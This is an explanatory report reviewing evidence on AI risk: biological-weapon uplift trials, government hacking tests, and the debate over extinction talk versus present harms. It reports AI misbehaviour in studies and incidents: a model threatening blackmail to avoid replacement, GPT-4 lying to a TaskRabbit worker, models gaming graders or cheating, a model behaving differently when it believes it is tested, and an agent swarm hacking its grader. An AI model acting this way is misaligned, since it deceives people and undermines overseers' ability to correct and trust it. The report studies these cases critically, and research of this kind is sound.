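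Evidence of rapid progress should have much less effect on those who doubt that capable systems will be misaligned, or who expect people to keep them under control. Greater ability could make control harder, because a more capable system has more ways around a safeguard, but it could also make control easier, as when Anthropic's agents found better ways to reduce deception than human researchers had. Capability scores can't show which effect is larger. A model may score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 whether or not it would accept correction, and none of these benchmarks tests what a model does when someone tries to switch it off.

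## Experiments on misuse and misaligned behaviour

Some researchers test what a model does when someone tries to switch it off. Others test misuse by asking people to play terrorists or criminals and measuring how much AI helps them. A single run can show that a behaviour is possible, and many runs can show how often it occurs under test conditions. Showing that a behaviour could cause a catastrophe is much harder, because it would have to succeed outside the laboratory, on a huge scale, against people trying to stop it.

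### RAND's trial of attack planning

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with AI help than with other tools alone. RAND ran one of the earliest controlled trials of uplift for biological weapons, using language models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reported the results.

The main comparison involved 12 teams of three people. Each team planned a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. They produced written plans and did no laboratory work.

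Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined each plan's biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product, because an attack needs both parts to work. One team scored 4.5 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of about 2.4, compared with an ordinary average of 2.9.

The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and those with a model averaged 3.30. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest score RAND considered satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not usefully help plan a biological attack.

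The trial was too small to support that conclusion. RAND's figures imply a 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on plan scores from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was roughly 1.4 points or larger. Scores for the four internet-only teams differed by as much as 1.3 points. Still, an improvement of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan's score only to 4.3, so the trial is better evidence that the plans were bad than that AI didn't help.

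The trial also partly measured the models' safeguards. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the internet. RAND added a team skilled at bypassing safeguards, and it received the highest score, 5.24. But the team's biology score came mainly from its members' careful reading of published research, and the experts did not discuss its plan together, a step that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

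Mouton and colleagues also cited a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 involved a biological weapon. They give the share as 0.0001%, but it is about 0.02%. The median death toll was zero. These figures are good evidence that such attacks are difficult without AI, but they can't show whether AI will make them easier. RAND noted that Aum Shinrikyo failed with a biological weapon because the cult did not understand the bacterium, and some people worry that AI could supply that kind of knowledge.

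Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, co-wrote a review that found studies of AI and biological risk to be immature and often speculative. It concluded that the available literature pointed to no immediate risk from current models.

### A second opinion from RAND

Other RAND researchers soon argued nearly the opposite. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey warned that flawed safety assessments could create a false sense of security. They posted a first version in June 2025, and RAND published the paper on 31 December. McKelvey had also contributed to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier warning published in *Nature*.

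Brent and McKelvey mainly disputed the argument that chatbots can't help much with making a biological weapon because the work requires a lot of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to put into words. As a counterexample, they cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They then questioned three models from 2024 and found that the models gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus. In their view, AI could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

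Their dialogues show that models can give correct instructions to researchers who know what to ask and can recognise a good answer. The study did not measure uplift, which requires laboratory tests. It had no comparison group working without AI, and no beginner tried to follow the instructions.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an early study, compared participants who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with participants who had only the internet. It had about ten participants, so it served more as a pilot for larger studies than as a test of the danger.

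The largest public trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in biology took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether beginners could use such knowledge (METR, 2026). A METR researcher therefore worked with Active Site, a research group that runs laboratory trials, to find out.

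The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They worked alone over eight weeks on tasks that together imitate making a virus, using a harmless one as a stand-in. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

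People with AI did get further before they failed, and they had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Analysing all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the data were also compatible with no benefit. Over the weeks, the AI users lowered their opinion of how much AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

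Some readers took the result as proof that tacit knowledge keeps beginners from making viruses. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, disputed that interpretation in November 2026. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on a task whose planning stage people could complete entirely on a computer.

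According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Many of the others had received wrong advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

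The 41% figure is probably too high for a typical beginner, because participants who planned well may also have been better at practical work. But the reanalysis weakens the claim that lack of hands-on skill was the only obstacle. It also qualifies Brent and McKelvey's finding, because models that can guide an expert accurately may still mislead a beginner who asks vague questions. The Active Site trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models gave beginners little help in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with them.

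### Who gets the help, and compared with what?

AI makes a much larger difference when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets with an expert comparison. Models working alone often did better than beginners with AI, so the beginners were not using the models' full capabilities.

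In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that agents could handle initial interactions with specialised biological software, which might lower the expertise that people need. The study did not show that an agent could design a weapon, and Lee and colleagues recommended testing design ability directly.

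Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. In an OpenAI trial published in January 2024, GPT-4 improved the accuracy of biology experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' answers by 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant. A null result among beginners is therefore only weak evidence that AI would not help a trained biologist who intends harm.

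A trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published in July 2026, covered more types of weapon (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased AI model from the start, some never used it, and some wrote a plan without it and then revised the plan with its help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones AI had contributed to.

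To count as uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the improvement for radiological weapons met this standard. After Amazon added safeguards, the researchers tested the model again and it no longer exceeded the limits. The strict standard prevents false alarms but makes a moderate real effect easier to miss.

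The chemical results show that correct instructions are not enough to produce uplift. Experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level or better in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans, the highest share for any type of weapon, but the plans showed no uplift by the trial's standard. For biology, the share was 19%, and there was also no uplift.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a test of whether the company's new model, Beam, would help a beginner plan a biological weapon more than the existing model Kimi K3 would. The trial was small and covered a single pathogen, and Reflection said the result was not statistically significant. Comparing a model with its rivals shows whether its release would add to the existing danger. But if every company does this, the danger can grow in steps that each look acceptable. For example, five successive releases that each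 increase the danger by 10% would together increase it by 61%.

Even clear uplift in one of these trials would be far from proof that a catastrophe is possible. Amazon's chemical, biological and radiological scenarios involved attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, whereas a global catastrophe could involve many millions, and RAND's extinction scenarios required killing nearly everyone. Researchers can test whether AI removes some of the early obstacles to an attack, but they cannot ethically test whether the attack would spread that far.

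### Breaking into a simulated company

Hacking is easier to test because researchers can build a realistic network and let a model attack it without harming anyone. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes a test of this kind that it ran. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder networks, including Zero Energy.

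In many hacking tests, the designers plant a weakness for participants to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the Zero Energy test had no planted weakness, and its design had passed a security review. OpenAI's two Astra models still broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The model might still fail sometimes, even under the same conditions. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts.

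Three conditions made the attack easier than it might be in reality:

- **The safeguards were off.** The test measured what the models can do, whereas a member of the public would also have to get past the restrictions on the released versions.
- **Nobody was defending the network.** A real security team might notice an intruder during the five hours and cut off its access.
- **The models had extra starting access.** The institute gave it to them by mistake when setting up the test, so they did not have to get as far on their own.

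The lack of safeguards is the least reassuring of these caveats, because someone could steal a model or remove its restrictions. The extra access weakens the result more. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the newer models' improvement is still striking, but these runs don't show how often the newer models would have succeeded without it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the institute's networks, responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The advice is reasonable because companies need time to improve their defences, and AI's ability to attack them improves within months.

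The test also supports Sebastian Mallaby's call for governments to test models before release. It only partly supports Dario Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet. A model that can break into one undefended network has one of the abilities a takeover would require, but it would also have to break into huge numbers of different systems and keep control of them while thousands of security teams tried to remove it. Criminals already use AI in real attacks, but the test can't show how much damage they could do.

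The result also does not show that the models would attack anyone on their own initiative. The institute set them the task, so it is mainly evidence about misuse. To assess misalignment, researchers need to know what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm.

### A lie and a threat

Brookings' July 2025 commentary cites two well-known tests as evidence of misalignment. In one, from 2023, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of a website. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and pretended to have a vision impairment so that the worker would solve the puzzle. Brookings calls this strategic deception and writes that the researchers gave the model no guidance on how to hire someone.

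GPT-4 had more help than the Brookings commentary suggests. The Alignment Research Center, which ran the test for OpenAI, had a researcher operate the web browser for the model. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out later in 2023 that the researcher had also suggested TaskRabbit. The lie does seem to have been GPT-4's own idea, but a single conversation shows only that the model could deceive someone and can't establish how often it would. The commentary also omits OpenAI's report that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources on its own.

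The other test comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a May 2025 report on the testing of the two models. Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails showing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as sharing Claude's values.

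Brookings describes the model as threatening a researcher who might shut it down before it had finished its tasks. In the test, that person was a fictional engineer, and the threat was about the model being replaced, not about an unfinished task. Because the threat was about replacement, the test is more relevant to the survival subgoal than Brookings' summary suggests, but the story is also less alarming because no real person was involved.

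Unlike the CAPTCHA story, the 84% figure is a proper measurement, but it applies only to this scenario, which Anthropic designed to leave the model a choice between blackmail and accepting its replacement. When the model had more options, it usually chose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reported that models from several other developers also resorted to blackmail in a similar set-up. The behaviour was therefore not peculiar to one company's training, though the researchers knew of no such case in real use.

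### Pleasing the grader

Cheating is less dramatic than blackmail but probably more informative, because it is closely connected with how developers train models. During reinforcement learning, a model might learn to aim for high scores from the person or program that grades its answers, instead of doing what its users want. The difference is hard to see in ordinary use because a good answer usually does both.

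Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models do what their grader rewards or what their users or developers want. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. In an invented example, a model might be taught that users want short answers but the grader rewards long ones, and then be asked a question. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader rewarded.

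This is better evidence about the cause of misaligned behaviour than any single story of a model lying, because the same model changed during training. OpenAI also had no obvious reason to want this result about its own methods. But the researchers studied only one run, and companies add safety training before they release a model. The study doesn't show how often released models prioritise a grader's approval, or that seeking approval would lead a model to seize power.

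Gray Swan, a security startup, has measured how often released models cheat. It launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Two of the models come from Google, and one cheated about eight times as often as the other, so differences between companies don't fully explain the range. The range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. Even the lowest rate could matter for a model that performs thousands of tasks a day. If runs are independent, a model that cheats 0.8% of the time has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs.

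GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are among the most capable models available, cheated least. This counts against the idea that greater ability always makes misalignment worse. But more capable models may have less need to cheat, or may be better at recognising a test or hiding what they did. The figures are too recent for policy institutes to have made much use of them. They also cover only scenarios chosen by Gray Swan, and cheating may be more or less common in real work.

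### Are the tests contrived?

Critics object that the researchers cause much of this behaviour themselves. The blackmail test gave the model a secret, a deadline and almost no other way to avoid replacement. A model trained on novels and film scripts might be continuing the story as a writer would. Even Nate Soares conceded that apparent escape attempts might have the same explanation.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues, who include researchers at the AI Security Institute, develop the criticism by comparing studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers credited their animals with human abilities on the basis of a few impressive anecdotes. One of them, Herbert Terrace, later studied film of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues warn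 that AI researchers may also be relying too heavily on anecdotes and attributing human traits to models without a clear theory.

The criticism applies well to the CAPTCHA story but less well to the reward-seeking study, which tested a specific hypothesis by comparing versions of the same model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but consider it an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release, rather than a sign of approaching disaster.

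Defenders of the tests reply that researchers have to create rare and dangerous conditions on purpose, because otherwise they would learn how a model behaves only after it had done harm. Car makers run crash tests for the same reason. This is a good answer to the claim that artificial tests are worthless. But engineers need accident records to know how often collisions happen, and artificial tests of a model likewise don't show how often the dangerous conditions would arise in ordinary use.

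Anthropic's blackmail test isn't enough to estimate how often a model would attempt blackmail in everyday use, because nobody has a good estimate of how often similar situations arise. Suppose a model handles a billion conversations a day. If one in ten million led to such a situation, there would be 100 a day, and at the 84% rate Anthropic measured, the model would attempt blackmail in 84 of them. If one in ten billion did, there would be about one attempt every 12 days.

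A model that reveals someone's secret harms that person just as much if it is imitating a character. Knowing whether it is playing a role does help predict its behaviour elsewhere, because a model that misbehaves only in stories with an obvious villain should cause less trouble in an ordinary office.

Lynch and colleagues found some evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not merely playing along with a test when it attempted blackmail. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If it had been playing along, the pattern should have been the reverse. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign the model's beliefs, and what it wrote may not reliably show what influenced it. But if models do behave better when they recognise a test, low rates of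 misconduct in the laboratory may understate the rates outside it.

Events outside the laboratory have also weakened part of the objection. The swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 tried to hack the program grading its work, so this kind of cheating also happens outside scenarios written by researchers. The objection is still stronger for blackmail, which has no comparable case among the incidents described here.

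A test of catastrophic misalignment would have to measure a model's ability and willingness to do harm together, but researchers now mostly study them separately. The hacking tests measure how well a model can attack when a person has told it to. The blackmail test measures willingness, but the only person the model can harm is an invented engineer. A useful next experiment would give a capable model an ordinary job on a realistic network, leave openings for an attack, and count how often it attacks without being asked.

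## Observed harms and the claim that extinction talk distracts from them

Courts and public inquiries have documented serious harm from automated systems, and some of the worst cases involved very simple software. Several institutes think governments should deal with such harms first. They include AlgorithmWatch in Berlin, the AI Now Institute in New York, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google.

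Think tank writers who object to the focus on extinction make three claims, often in the same paragraph: there is more evidence for present harms than for future catastrophes, talk of extinction takes attention and money away from those harms, and such talk helps the companies that issue the warnings. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### The case for putting present harms first

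Three days after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, DAIR published a reply by Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*. They complained that the institute's letter addressed none of the harm AI was already causing. They listed worker exploitation, the taking of people's data, the proliferation of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products produce.

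Two years later, AlgorithmWatch set out the position at greater length in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The group says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to letting artificial general intelligence dominate the debate. It argues that people who treat the technology's arrival as inevitable present a policy choice as a fact of nature. In its view, governments then ask how to align superintelligence instead of asking which systems they want and who should build them.

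Loi and colleagues mainly criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. If the future could hold ten trillion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would count as saving ten million lives, more than any hospital could save. They object that human rights and dignity can't be included in such a calculation, so anyone who does it ends up ignoring them.

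This is a good objection to people who multiply a tiny probability by a vast number of future lives, but it doesn't apply to someone who thinks the risk is large and near. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would be alarming even if only people already alive counted. To answer him, Loi and colleagues have to rely on their other point, that such probabilities are personal judgements with no data behind them.

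They also suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy, which would make countries less able to cooperate and unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misalignment, and admit that the possible bias against such long causal chains needs more research. If they are right, longtermists also have a reason to care about present harms. This is in tension with their claim that real dialogue is impossible while longtermist methods dominate.

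### Two cases of documented harm

In February 2025 Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The best-known Australian and Dutch cases involved welfare payments.

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. It was meant to detect overpaid benefits by spreading a person's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits from January to June, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. They would be flagged as having hidden income and owing a debt. In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least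 A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and not having Dutch nationality raised a claimant's risk score. Officials often treated small mistakes as fraud and demanded the whole benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

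The evidence for these harms is much stronger than any evidence for an AI catastrophe. The victims can be identified, their financial losses are documented, and a court or inquiry has examined what happened to them. But the totals count everyone harmed by a policy, including people whom software did not harm. Many Dutch parents suffered because the law was harsh and officials suspected them, whether or not the algorithm had flagged them. Robodebt's central calculation was simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, and many people would hesitate to call it AI.

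That simplicity supports a point in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, which Davies and Birtwistle (2023) wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They argued that risk depends heavily on where people use a system, not just on its technical ability. A crude calculation can hurt hundreds of thousands of people if a government applies it automatically to those least able to contest the result. Because these cases involved such simple systems, they provide almost no evidence about whether a far more capable system could escape control.

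Good evidence that a harm exists doesn't make it the most important one to worry about. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The title of one reply, *Big bang, low bar*, sums up the usual answer that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. People think about insurance the same way, and it is sensible as long as the required probability stays above zero. Otherwise, anyone who could imagine a large enough disaster could claim the whole budget, which is roughly what Loi and colleagues fear.

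### Does reading about extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics had claimed for years that extinction talk distracts from AI's observed harms before anyone tested the claim properly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

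Participants in the main treatment groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The two researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

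The existential headlines did affect people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If extinction talk distracts people, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
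| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if all of them were false.

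Only one of the seven effects is negative. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by almost half a point out of ten, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study didn't replicate this. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher, which excludes a drop as big as the earlier one. The two studies differed, however, in that half of the second study's sample was British and each person in it rated fewer statements. The paper's title is slightly stronger than its results support, but the results are still much closer to "no distraction" than to what the critics predicted.

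Some proponents have overstated what the experiments show. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The experiments tested whether alarming stories change what people think about other harms, but could not test whether they displace coverage of those harms. If extinction takes up a newspaper's front page, a reader may never hear about the welfare algorithm. Participants in the experiments all received a question about immediate harms, which reminded them that such harms exist.

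Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. In their view, extinction warnings have failed to keep the public engaged, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Lawmakers, who set budgets, may react differently. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, thinks the existential risk movement has been much better than sceptics at persuading lawmakers and journalists, though he offers no data. If he is right, the distraction happens among those two groups, and a survey of the public wouldn't detect it.

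### Budgets, staff and legislative time

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, suggest asking three questions about each supposed effect of extinction talk: whether it happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. Critics say, for instance, that the warnings attract investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a side in this argument, but the questions are fair to both sides.

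Britain is the clearest example of a government dropping work on a present harm. When the government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 his successor's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that his department was handling those through other programmes. Birtwistle told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms.

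Extinction talk is unlikely to have caused this change, even though the change looks like what the critics had predicted. Kyle made the announcement in the week of the Paris summit, when policymakers were turning away from existential risk. He gave priority to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the last two are present harms. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) connects the change to a wider turn towards defence and national security, which seems right. However, Kyle also wrote that the government couldn't ignore risks from the models themselves, so the institute kept extreme risks in its remit but dropped bias.

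In the United States, Loi and colleagues point to a fellowship from Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI. The fellowship is evidence of access, but concern about extinction doesn't seem to have taken over the forums. One of the nine dealt with doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. One of the few AI-related laws that Congress later passed, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

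European legislators don't seem to have lost interest in present harms either. They were negotiating the final terms of the EU's AI Act in late 2023, when extinction warnings were widespread. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* praised the act for paying attention to immediate harms and human rights, although it saw loopholes. CSIS, by contrast, complained that the act did too little about existential risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

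The evidence on money and staff is weaker. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, but they don't give a figure for research on present harms or show where the money would otherwise have gone. The foundation also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and those causes would probably have received the money before algorithmic discrimination did.

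To compare staffing, they looked at job listings at Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 and thought that speculative scenarios got substantial resources, while research on societal impacts had fewer openings. They published no count, and their example of a societal impacts job is an environmental and supply chain manager, which is not a research role.

The distraction claim is most convincing for events with limited seats and time, where attention to one subject leaves less for another. Britain invited only a small part of civil society to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to the *Civil Society Communique* (2023), whose signatories include the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now. The summit focused largely on the most advanced models. Two months earlier, Davies and Birtwistle had warned that a definition of safety built mainly on extreme risks would leave every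 existing AI system outside international rules. It is harder to say whether the summit's focus changed any later budget or law. Testing that would mean following teams and budgets from before the 2023 extinction warnings to some years after, and comparing them with similar ones that the warnings didn't affect.

### Do the warnings help the companies?

AI companies' political spending fits poorly with the idea that they spread fear to get regulation. Extinction talk could still help the companies even if nobody planned it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives several ways this could work. Warnings make flawed products look all-powerful, which encourages more people to use them. They also feed the idea of an arms race with China and reduce a broad debate about AI in society to whether to speed up or slow down.

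Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. An essay reprinted in Deccan Herald as *AI causes real harm* complains that company executives who met President Biden that July got away with "toothless" voluntary commitments.

The export controls on chips support AI Now's point about the arms race. The charge that warnings make weak products seem powerful was reasonable in 2023, but it is less convincing now that models can prove open conjectures and break into hardened networks. AI Now also gives no figure for how many people started using AI because of warnings that it might kill them.

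Loi and colleagues argue that longtermist ethics suits companies because it focuses on risks that don't threaten current profits. If superintelligence stays under control, the profits are safe, and if it doesn't, their loss won't matter because no one will survive. But this focus suits companies only as long as the warnings don't lead to enforceable rules. A rule that delayed a finished model's release for six months of testing would immediately cost its developer money.

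The best version of the complaint, made by Gebru and colleagues, is that language treating AI systems as agents draws attention away from the responsibility of the people who build them. Headlines about AI "escaping" in summer 2026 illustrate the problem, because somebody at each company chose to run those models and decided how closely to watch them. But a person can worry about loss of control and still hold the company responsible, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they recommend legal liability for developers.

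### Remedies that serve both concerns

Many proponents and critics want some of the same measures. Gebru and colleagues agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media. Davies and Birtwistle wrote that the choice between risks "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing before release and more accountability for developers would help with many of them. In March 2024 AI Now and other groups wrote to the US commerce secretary about the priorities of the government's new AI Safety Institute. According to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), they insisted that work on theoretical risks begins with the ways AI is hurting people today.

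If developers and government departments had to report serious failures to one authority, for example, the same form could record a benefits system that bills people for debts they don't owe and an agent that breaks out of a test environment. Inspectors who had investigated hundreds of ordinary failures would presumably be better at investigating an extraordinary one. Disclosure of training data, which Gebru and colleagues want for the sake of artists and workers, could also help outsiders judge whether a model has learned something dangerous.

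However, the overlap has limits. A laboratory test of Robodebt would have found that it calculated debts as designed. The fault was that the calculations had no legal basis, and government lawyers had questioned their legality in 2014, before the scheme began. Its victims needed a quick, independent appeal, which would be no protection against an engineered virus. Testing a model for bias also takes different skills and data from testing whether it can help with biological weapons, so an agency with 100 staff still has to divide them between the two. Britain's institute could already test models when it stopped working on bias.

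### What attackers are doing with AI

Hacking with AI, previously a predicted harm, is now an observed one. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI (NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026; summarised in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

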